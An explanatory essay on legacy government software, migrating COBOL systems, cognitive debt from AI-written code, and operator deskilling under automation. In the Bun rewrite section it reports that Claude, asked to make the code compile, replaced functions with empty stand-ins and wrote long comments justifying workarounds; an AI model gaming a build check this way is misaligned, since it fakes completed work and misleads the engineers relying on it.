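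That advice suits a compiler better than a benefits system. A programming language is defined separately from any compiler, so a new team can start from the definition. After forty years of amendments, a benefits program may contain rules that nobody has collected anywhere else, and a team that discards the program loses the only full list. Naur expected a new team reviving a program to arrive at a different theory from the original authors', one that might not fit the program text everywhere. That theory may still be good enough if the team finds the mismatches before the public does.

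Naur thought that avoiding the need for a revival requires newcomers to work closely with people who already have the theory. Logic interviewed a developer who had, for more than thirty years, single-handedly maintained a computer system he had built for American veterans' appeals. Its replacement will pass from one fixed-term employee to the next. This removes the dependence on a single career, but if Naur is right, it will work only if each employee spends some time working with the previous one.

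### GAO's review of old federal systems

A legacy system is an old computer system still in use whose language, hardware or authors are becoming hard to find. The US government has many such systems. It spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of it to operate and maintain existing IT, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025).

For that review, GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise, and they named 69. It scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, operating cost, security risk, vendor support and use of an outdated language. The 11 highest-scoring systems, which GAO identified as most in need of modernisation, were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. The two Treasury systems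 among them, aged 51 and 59, use COBOL and assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions.

GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025) reports that agencies had finished modernising three of them by February 2025, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. The Department of Health and Human Services expected its system to take another decade, and the Department of Homeland Security had no completion date.

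The plans for the 11 newer cases give little reason to expect much faster progress. GAO checks whether a plan includes milestones, a description of the work, and what will happen to the old system. Three systems had plans with all three elements, six had incomplete plans, and two had no plan. Work had reportedly begun on seven of the eight systems without a full plan. GAO suggested that Congress require such plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

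Kevin Walsh, who directs this work at GAO, says in the podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that old systems cost more to maintain partly because the staff who knew how to maintain them have often retired or left. But the attributes that GAO names publicly cover the technology, its risks and its cost, not whether anyone can explain the system's rules. A fifteen-year-old system in a current language, whose authors all left last year, would probably score well on these attributes.

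### The unemployment systems of 2020

American states run their own unemployment insurance, and in March 2020 the pandemic overwhelmed many of their systems. Every week for the rest of that year, more people filed new claims than in any week between 1967 and the start of the emergency. Websites crashed and telephone lines jammed. New Jersey Governor Phil Murphy publicly appealed for people with COBOL skills, as WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reports. According to Michigan Public (2020), a 78-year-old programmer named Hinshaw kept a roster of 350 veterans for such emergencies and was ready to send them.

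Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, tried to measure what the old systems cost. Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compared the 28 states whose benefit systems still used COBOL with the 22 that had replaced it. Credit and debit card spending moved together in the two groups until the emergency began, and both reached their lowest point on 30 March. The COBOL states then recovered more slowly. From mid-March to the end of December, their spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more than the other states' did, measured against January. For scale, the average fall across all states was 7.3 points. Navarrete calculates that the old systems lowered American GDP by at least $40 billion. (A figure of $105 billion is also in circulation, and Larson (2026) repeats it in *Don't Inhale*, a column in WIRED.)

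The comparison is less secure because states did not get COBOL at random. States that still used it were more likely to vote Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about Covid, so they might have spent less regardless of their benefits. Navarrete adjusts for this by using each state's 2016 Republican vote as a proxy for caution, but this is only a rough correction.

Late payments are more direct evidence. The share of first payments that arrived more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere, and caution about the virus wouldn't obviously slow down paperwork. The true difference is probably larger, because the data leave out the time people spent trying to file a claim.

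Hicks argues that governments wrongly blamed COBOL. In New Jersey, later investigations traced the errors and slowdowns to the website where people filed claims, which used Java, a much newer language. The COBOL programs that processed the claims kept running. Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020) adds that New Jersey hired no COBOL developers because it instead needed a way to handle large numbers of online forms. Hicks ultimately blames state budgets, which had led governments to lay off the people who would have maintained the systems.

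The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Navarrete uses COBOL as a sign that a state's whole system, including its website, is old, and accepts that the language can do anything a modern one can. The estimate could therefore be right even if no COBOL program failed anywhere. Hicks's detailed evidence comes mainly from one state.

They do disagree about whether the COBOL systems were hard to change. Navarrete gives telling examples, though they don't isolate the language as the cause. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, and programmers had been extending it for 50 years. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000 claims, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and people had to handle each one. The new federal programmes made these cases more complicated, and the unit that handled them grew from 16 staff to 140.

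Old software also affected what Congress enacted. An adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that policymakers wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost earnings. But changing the states' systems to calculate this would have taken too long, so they added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. As a result, more than half of recipients got more in benefits than they had earned at work.

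Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than the others, so anyone judging their systems by routine performance would have thought they worked well. This is how Naur expected a dead program to look. But slow changes alone can't prove that nobody understood the systems, because a shortage of staff or money would have looked much the same from outside.

Rewriting the software should help a state if the main trouble was the language or the old machines. But if Hicks is right about staffing, a state could rewrite everything in Java, dismiss the people who did it, and be in the same position within a few years.

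### Moving to a new system

Instead of rewriting an old COBOL system, an institution can move the unchanged program to cheaper machines, tidy its code, or buy a commercial product, according to Anthropic's guide. O'Reilly describes owners who run the old program on an emulator, put modern software around it and hope never to touch it. This gives them more time but is a poor long-term plan.

For those who do rewrite, the work goes roughly as follows.

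1. **Map the dependencies.** List the programs, the files they share and the order in which they run. Two programs that never call each other may still depend on each other, because one writes a file that the other reads.
2. **Recover the rules.** Find the law, contract or decision behind each calculation. Clerks and lawyers may know more about this than programmers.
3. **Record present behaviour in tests.** Give the old program a wide range of cases and save its answers, including the ones that look wrong.
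4. **Run old and new side by side.** Feed both the same cases and explain every difference.
5. **Switch over.** Move one component at a time, so that a failure is small and easy to reverse, and then turn the old one off.

One word can change the result of a COBOL calculation. In an invented example, an employer's program calculates a 6.2% tax with Hicks's line of COBOL, which ends with the word "ROUNDED". With that word, COBOL normally rounds to the nearest cent and rounds an exact half up. If a programmer leaves it out, COBOL drops any fraction of a cent. C#, one of the languages to which states have moved their benefit systems, rounds an exact half to the nearest even cent by default.

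| Weekly earnings | Exact tax | COBOL without "ROUNDED" | COBOL with "ROUNDED" | C# default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $641.00 | $39.742 | $39.74 | $39.74 | $39.74 |
| $643.00 | $39.866 | $39.86 | $39.87 | $39.87 |
| $647.50 | $40.145 | $40.14 | $40.15 | $40.14 |

A test that uses only the first worker passes whichever rule the new program follows. The second worker's pay shows whether the program drops the fraction, but only the third worker's pay distinguishes the rules in the last two columns. At this tax rate, those two rules give different results only when earnings end in $7.50, or one amount in a thousand. If the final digits of earnings were evenly spread, a random sample of 300 payslips would miss the difference about three times in four. Someone who knows the rule can make sure the test includes such a case.

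(The new program must also store money exactly. As Vlad Mihalcea's *60 years of COBOL* explains, fixed-point arithmetic matters a great deal for sums of money, and COBOL's designers provided for it. In many newer languages the ordinary type of number holds most decimal fractions only approximately.)

Suppose the old program does drop the fraction. The team can see this in a minute, but still has to find out why. A regulation may require it, or the original programmer may have forgotten the word and a colleague later adjusted the annual accounts to match. If a regulation requires it, the new program must do the same. If it was a mistake, somebody with authority has to decide whether to correct it, which would mean changing the accounts program too.

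The team has to settle even the trivial rules before it can see the important differences between the two programs. With 100,000 employees, rounding instead of dropping the fraction of a cent would change about 50,000 payslips a week, by a total of roughly $500. Such a small sum makes it tempting to guess the rule, but each of those payslips would show up as a difference when the programs ran side by side, and a serious error affecting thirty people could easily go unnoticed among them.

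Recording present behaviour protects people from accidental changes, but it also preserves old mistakes. A test that expects $39.86 shows that the old program produced $39.86, and gives no assurance that this was correct. (Formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a program satisfies an exact written statement, would cover every amount, but somebody must still know which rule to write down.)

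Running both systems is also a strain. Navarrete notes that before the pandemic GAO had found some states struggling to modernise, partly because they had trouble running old and new systems together. If nobody plans the old system's retirement, running both can become permanent. Walsh says "the last thing we want is a new system and an old system", with both to maintain.

Large migrations have been slow and costly. Starting in 2012, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reportedly spent five years and US$750 million moving its core software off COBOL and a mainframe. In 2018, the magazine Increment could not determine how the effort had ended.

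### What AI can recover from old code

In its February 2026 guide to COBOL modernisation, Anthropic argued that these projects had stalled mainly because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI had removed this obstacle. It said that its coding tool, Claude Code, can now do most of that analysis. The tool reads the whole codebase, traces how data moves through it, finds hidden dependencies and describes what each part does. Anthropic says that teams can therefore finish "in quarters instead of years".

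Investors reacted by selling shares in IBM, which supplies and services the mainframes on which most COBOL runs. The shares fell 13.2% that day, their worst fall since October 2000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*.

IBM replied that Anthropic was solving the easier problem. Thomas (2026), an IBM executive, wrote in *Lost in Translation* that translating code is different from modernising a platform, and that most companies get into trouble with the work that translation leaves undone. A spokesperson quoted in QOSHE's *IBM stock falls after Anthropic says AI can now modernize old software* (2026) said the harder tasks were redesigning the data, replacing the software that runs the programs, keeping transactions intact, and matching the speed of hardware and software that IBM had tuned together for decades.

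Anthropic profits if customers believe that leaving the mainframe has become cheap, and IBM profits if they believe it is still difficult. Their claims are compatible, though. AI may have made the analysis much cheaper without reducing the cost of the rest of the project, in which case the total cost falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of analysis. *IBM vs. Anthropic*, a comparison by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that AI speeds up the analysis and conversion of code, but doesn't yet cover everything that decides whether a migration succeeds, such as moving the data and proving that the new system behaves like the old one.

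Given how much code AI now writes, there is little reason to doubt that it can read COBOL well, and its ability to read thousands of files together suits the first step of a migration. Anthropic's case is weaker where it depends on people. Its guide says that the developers who built these systems retired years ago and took their knowledge with them. Yet it expects "your COBOL engineers" to supply the regulatory requirements and business priorities, and the customer's team to judge whether the AI's tests are sufficient. An institution that still has such engineers is already in a fairly good position, but one that has lost them will find those judgements the hardest part of the job.

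Anthropic also describes the lost knowledge as existing "only in the code itself", while Naur would have denied that it was there. The truth is probably in between and depends on the rule. AI can tell from the code that a program drops fractions of a cent. It may also find a regulation from the right year that explains this, and a lawyer can then check the suggestion far more quickly than a team could have searched for the regulation. But if the rule came from a conversation in 1974, an explanation that only sounds right could do more harm than no explanation, because people would stop looking for the reason.

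Anthropic's guide gives no measured results from a migration. A customer weighing the claim should ask for figures from finished migrations: how long each step took, how many differences appeared when the two systems ran side by side, and how many of those the team explained. The customer should also ask whether its own staff could change the new system a year later. If they accepted the translation without understanding it, they have replaced an old program that nobody can explain with a new one that nobody can explain, and taken on cognitive debt.

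### The seeds of the elliptic curves

In October 2026 AI answered an old question about where some numbers in a US standard for digital signatures came from, after human memory had misled people. The standard, adopted in 2000, relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. Each curve's definition depends on an arbitrary starting number, or seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Most researchers trusted the curves, but some people suspected that the agency had chosen seeds that gave it a secret way in.

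The best available explanation came from the recollections of Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He reportedly made the seeds from a humorous phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and forgot the exact words. The colleague who wrote the code didn't remember the details either, and nobody could find the archives. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could find where the seeds came from.

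*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase. In under 30 minutes, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started from the computer's clock on various dates in 1997 and 1998, and that there had been no phrase.

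Valsorda (2026) independently confirmed this by writing a new program that produced the published seeds, and announced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. This result makes a hidden weakness much less plausible, because someone who could choose only when to start the generator would have had too little freedom to aim for a rare kind of weak curve.

This case gives people who collect know-how by interviewing retired experts some reason for caution. Solinas was the obvious person to ask, and the story was specific enough to keep others searching for a sentence that did not exist. The story could be false without anyone having lied. The Moscow physicist who misremembered the quality of a sapphire crystal could check his notebooks, but here there were none. Starting without the story may have helped the model, though one case can't establish that.

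This kind of answer was also unusually easy to check. The seeds had been public for 25 years, so anyone could test a proposed explanation by seeing whether it reproduced them exactly. There is nothing so definite to check a proposed reason for a rounding rule against.

Even here, one of the original choices remains unexplained. Anyone can now reproduce the published numbers, but Valsorda found that the method produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the standard contains. The 1997 program may have had a bug that made it reject good seeds about half the time, though no explanation for the missing seeds fits well.

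## Keeping engineers able to understand code that AI writes

An institution usually loses its understanding of a COBOL system over decades, as people retire. A team that uses AI can end up in the same position within weeks, with a new, working program that nobody on the team has ever understood. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, saw something like this in a course where student teams built software at the speed AI now allows. By the eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the program should work together.

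### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes harder. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) adds cognitive debt, which is the gaps in a team's understanding of its software, and intent debt, which is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons.

Suppose the employer's tax program from the COBOL example drops fractions of a cent. If the calculation is repeated in twelve files, so that a programmer has to make every change twelve times, the team has technical debt. If nobody on the team knows that the annual accounts depend on the calculation, the team has cognitive debt. If no document records whether a regulation requires dropping the fractions, the team has intent debt.

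AI can reduce the first of these by tidying code and writing tests, but Storey argues that it tends to increase the other two. People who write code by hand, even badly, form some picture of how it works as they go, and people who accept generated code may not. Each of these two debts also makes the other worse, because newcomers struggle to understand a program whose purpose nobody wrote down, and without that understanding they can't write it down themselves. A team can tidy messy code years later, but the reason for a decision may be lost by then, as COBOL maintainers have found.

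No single person has ever understood the whole of a large system. For Storey, the team needs to understand enough between them to change it safely. Storey first described cognitive debt as the erosion of that shared understanding. Storey's (2026) definition in *Cognitive Tours* also covers its absence, which suits AI-written code better because the team may never have understood that code.

Some practitioners reply that developers often don't need this understanding, just as managers have always had to trust their staff. They are probably right about prototypes that the team will throw away, but the comparison is weaker for software that has to last. A manager can ask an employee why they made a decision, while an AI agent that rereads the code next year can only suggest what the reason might have been.

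### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program for running and packaging software written in JavaScript, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, without AI, in the language Zig. Programmers using Zig have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in this kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude rewrite Bun in Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

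Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives the figures. The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. About 64 copies of Claude worked on it at a time, and the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun the previous December, and Sumner works there.)

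An engineer who reads 400 lines an hour for forty hours a week would need about 1,340 hours, or 33 weeks, to read the old code. The Rust version, which the team now has to maintain, has about 780,000 lines and would take 1,950 hours, or 49 weeks. Reading both to compare them would take 82 weeks. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, nearly 200 times this engineer's reading speed.

So nobody could have read all of the new Bun before Sumner merged it. Sumner read much of it alongside the original, but mostly relied on tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux they make about 1.4 million separate checks of its behaviour. Sumner merged the new version only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every one passed on all six platforms.

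Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, under instructions to assume the change was wrong. Sumner also watched for problems with the process itself. When the task was to make everything compile, Claude began replacing functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

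The rewrite still broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all since repaired. Most of these faults came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check that always ran. Rust omits that kind of check from release builds, so the step was lost too. The debug build worked, and a person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference.

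Another fault would have been easier for a reader to catch. Claude had set a size to 64 where the original used 2,048, and had left a comment marking the number as a placeholder. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests passed, but real projects ran into the limit.

Sumner says the team can still understand Bun, because the Rust follows the Zig so closely that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new. This is plausible, though Sumner offers no test of it. The close match also makes Bun an unusually favourable case. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Bun had both because people had spent years building it.

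OpenAI describes an internal project that began with no human-written code. Three engineers directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and after five months they had roughly a million lines, including tools and documentation. At 400 lines an hour, each engineer would have needed about 21 weeks of full-time reading to cover a third of it, which is nearly the whole five months.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

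In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

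The people with AI scored about 50% on average, and those without it about 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, which Shen and Tamkin attribute to the people without AI having run into more errors and had to solve them alone. The people with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four people without AI did not.

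Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
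| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the people who had no AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. How people used the assistant may not explain the whole loss, because they chose for themselves how to use it. The curious ones may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. The highest score also comes from only two people.

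In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well people understand a particular piece of code they have just produced. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one method (a small, self-contained piece of a program) by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods and asked the participants to find them.

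| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

People were therefore 20% faster at searching for errors in code they had written by hand. Using AI saved ten minutes of writing and added only half a minute of searching, but people also missed 20% of the errors in code they had written with AI, compared with 11.5% in code they had written by hand. Both versions had passed the researchers' tests, so passing them didn't show which code people understood less well.

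Judging roughly from the last column, 400 lines an hour is probably too fast for careful checking. At that speed, a reader covers about 28 lines in four minutes. The participants spent that long on a single unfamiliar method and still missed a third of the errors. At 200 lines an hour, reading the new Bun would take nearly two working years.

Participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those in code written with AI. They searched soon after writing the code, so this advantage may well shrink over months.

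### How far the experiments carry

The two experiments found effects in the same direction, but both used short tasks and few people. In the second, the difference in time per error between handwritten and AI-assisted code was barely statistically significant. Neither experiment followed a team maintaining a large system for years, where cognitive debt should matter most.

Both studies also used AI much weaker than today's. Shen and Tamkin's participants had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Oertel and colleagues ran a small model on their own computer to protect participants' data, and in ten trials it never solved one of the three tasks at the first attempt. Participants had to repair the code, which probably taught them something about it. A current model would give them less to repair. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that its code might be closer to what participants expected and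 so easier to follow. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people don't have to write as many questions.

Other evidence is mixed. Oertel and colleagues summarise a study by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI. In another study, by Balepur and colleagues, 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent remembered much less about their code and the purpose of its parts than those who used a chatbot. The second result is more worrying because agents have since become the normal way to write code with AI, but the study had no group working by hand.

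AI can also help people learn. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people who asked AI for explanations understood more, and people who asked it for solutions understood less. It also cites an analysis of many coding studies that found no significant overall effect of AI on learning, as one would expect if some people learned from AI while others had it do the work for them.

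### What developers do with generated code

Surveys suggest that many working developers use AI-generated code without fully reading or understanding it. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. Only 25% thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. Nearly all (93%) agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then could not explain.

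*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second survey in Bangladesh, found that 90% of 137 software professionals regularly verified AI-generated code. This need not contradict the previous finding, because people can verify code without understanding it by running the program and looking at its output. That was the most common form of verification in the survey by Latif and colleagues.

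People who read the code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, but they may be more careful in general, and all the data are self-reported. About half of those with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of the rest.

Some developers accepted code they had not checked or did not trust. One kept doubtful code because throwing it away would have wasted the cost of generating it. Another wrote that the "confident tone" of the AI's summary "did the reviewing for me", and merged the change after a quick look.

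Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Job title and years of experience made little difference.

Two developers had typed almost none of their code and were just as quick. Their teams kept a shared file of conventions that the AI had to follow, so the AI put everything where the developers expected to find it. If this holds more widely, a team can keep some of its understanding by controlling the form of the code, without writing or reading all of it. Bun's new code closely resembles its old code, which may help its team in the same way.

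The evidence for this comes from only two people, and finding the right file falls well short of understanding what is in it. The convention files also need checking. Latif and colleagues cite a study of 238 public instruction files for AI agents, in which more than 99% had at least one recognised flaw and the average file had more than ten.

### Practices and the evidence for them

Asking the AI for explanations has the best experimental support of the practices that teams now use or propose. Shen and Tamkin's results don't show that it matters whether people ask before or after the code is written, although asking before is common advice. The two people who got the code first and asked afterwards scored highest. The three successful groups all tried to understand the answer.

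People may need reminders to limit how much help they take from AI. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people practised fractions. All except a control group had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. Some of those with the assistant also saw regular messages about how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their learning. These messages roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%. Offering points for using less help made no detectable difference. Practising fractions is very different from working on production code, but an employer could cheaply try similar messages.

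The evidence for limiting how much code each person reviews is only indirect. Seven of the developers Oertel and colleagues interviewed already ask AI for smaller pieces at a time so they can understand them better. A limit would also reduce output. OpenAI's three engineers merged about 1,500 changes of roughly 670 lines each, or 3.5 changes per engineer per day. Reading them all would have taken each engineer almost six hours a day. If the company had allowed each engineer two hours a day for review and merged only what somebody had read, it would have produced about a third as much code. Few companies will accept that for all their code, so it makes sense to apply the strictest limits to code whose failure would do the most harm.

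Writing down the reasons for a design takes less effort. Storey recommends a short record of each important decision, covering what the team chose, why, and what it rejected. This recommendation is based on experience and theory, and Storey has not tested it. Before the Bun rewrite, Sumner similarly spent three hours with Claude on a guide to how each Zig pattern should be translated into Rust, which gave the AI reviewers something definite to check the new code against.

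Naur's compiler programmers had good documents and still damaged the design, so records alone are unlikely to be enough. Storey also warns against having AI write explanations that nobody on the team works through, because such explanations make a team look as though it understands its software. *Cognitive Tours* presents a prototype tool designed to avoid this. It leads a newcomer from what users need, through the design decisions, to the code and its tests. AI suggests stops along the way and looks for ones that have gone out of date, but people choose what matters and write the narrative.

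Some of the developers Latif and colleagues observed keep the login system or the structure of the data for themselves, because mistakes there have serious consequences. This is a version of giving each part of a system a named owner, which seems sensible, but none of these researchers tested whether it improves understanding. Naming an owner could even hide a lack of understanding, since an engineer can accept responsibility for code without being able to explain it. And if the owner is the only person who understands the code, the team would lose that understanding if the owner left (a truck factor of one).

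Comprehension checks are therefore worth having alongside owners. Latif and colleagues' method would suit most teams. Someone chooses a piece of the AI's work and asks the person responsible to find it, explain it and make a small change. Planting errors in a copy of the code, as Oertel and colleagues did, gives a score that a team can compare over time. Waiting some weeks before testing would be better, so that people can't rely on remembering what they saw.

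Asking engineers how well they understand the code is easier but less reliable. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their understanding higher found errors faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings reported no difference in understanding between their handwritten and AI-assisted code, although the group as a whole did worse on the AI-assisted code. A check also has to prevent people from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about a third and then a quarter of the people who had agreed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings. Screen recording solved the problem in their main experiment, though employees may not welcome it.

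### How the loss shows

Cognitive debt can build up for a long time while a team delivers working software on schedule. Storey lists several signs that it has become serious:

- developers are reluctant to change parts of the system
- changes have results that nobody expected
- newcomers take a long time to become useful, even with documentation, and their colleagues struggle to help them
- people no longer know which colleague understands what, and ask the AI instead
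- the team worries about what will happen if one particular person leaves

One developer in the survey by Latif and colleagues noticed the problem during a code review. In the first month of a new job, the developer submitted code written mostly by AI, couldn't answer when a reviewer asked about its structure, and had to go back and learn how it worked. This was a fairly harmless way to find out, and it happened only because the reviewer asked why the code was built that way as well as whether it worked.

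Most of these signs can have other causes. Engineers may be reluctant to change code because it is a mess, as Storey's students believed, and newcomers may be slow because they have had little training. Unexpected results are probably the most useful sign, because a team can look for them. Before making a change, an engineer can write down what it should affect and then compare that with what happens. An engineer whose predictions are often wrong does not understand that part of the system well enough to change it safely, even if the tests catch every mistake.

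## Keeping operators able to take over from automation

An operator may have to take over within minutes when automation fails, whereas an engineer who has lost track of how a program works can usually study it for a few days before changing anything. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic account of why taking over so quickly is difficult in *Ironies of Automation*. Writing mainly about process plants, she argued that automating one can leave its operators badly prepared for the emergencies they are there to handle.

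### Why automation makes taking over harder

The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operators are left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
2. An operator usually takes over because something is already wrong, so the job then calls for more skill than ordinary running did.
3. Skill fades when people don't use it, and routine work was how operators used it.
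4. Watching a machine does not replace that practice, and people are bad at it.

It follows that the most reliable automation, which operators hardly ever have to touch, may need the most spending on operator training.

Operators' feel for the controls fades when they don't use them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct again. After a long time only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own last adjustment. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people learn little of it in a classroom without practical exercises.

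Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone called to an emergency has to act without that picture.

Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The system therefore needs alarms to detect problems, and someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators have little basis for judging which of its decisions are wrong.

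In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were relying on skills that later operators would never acquire. Deskilling is when a person's skill declines, or never develops, because a machine does the task.

The argument matters only where people have to take over. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have it shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. The remaining cases are systems such as aircraft in flight, which nobody can simply switch off.

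### What airline pilots keep and lose

Experiments can measure how quickly unused skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. They flew on autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows how to steer), and then by hand from the basic instruments alone.

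The pilots' hand-flying skills had lasted well, although only two of them said they ever practised with both aids off. Using basic instruments on the approach to the airport area, they went off course once in 48 assignments. They missed 7 of 48 speed targets, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance.

The pilots did much worse when the researchers took away the computer that keeps track of the route. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the old radio navigation equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the minimum altitude, six failed to fly the published heading after breaking off the landing, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

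The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify the fault.

| Pilots, out of 16, who… | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| left their altitude or heading, or nearly stalled | 12 | 6 | 15 |
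| diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many kept following the faulty instrument. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot flying without automation needs a mental picture of the flight: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." Plant operators used to come in early to build a very similar picture.

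Nobody had tested the pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study's results may only show that navigating is harder than steering. But Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived surprisingly well, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

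Pilots whose minds wandered more during the 747 sessions made more navigation errors. This may be because following the automation closely keeps a pilot's skills fresh, or because better pilots concentrate better.

These results are worrying for anyone who supervises a machine-run system. Taking over from software involves very little steering and mostly requires diagnosing problems and keeping track of what is happening, which are the skills that had declined most.

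### Endoscopists before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs that doctors who use AI lose skills even though they still do most of the task themselves. An endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

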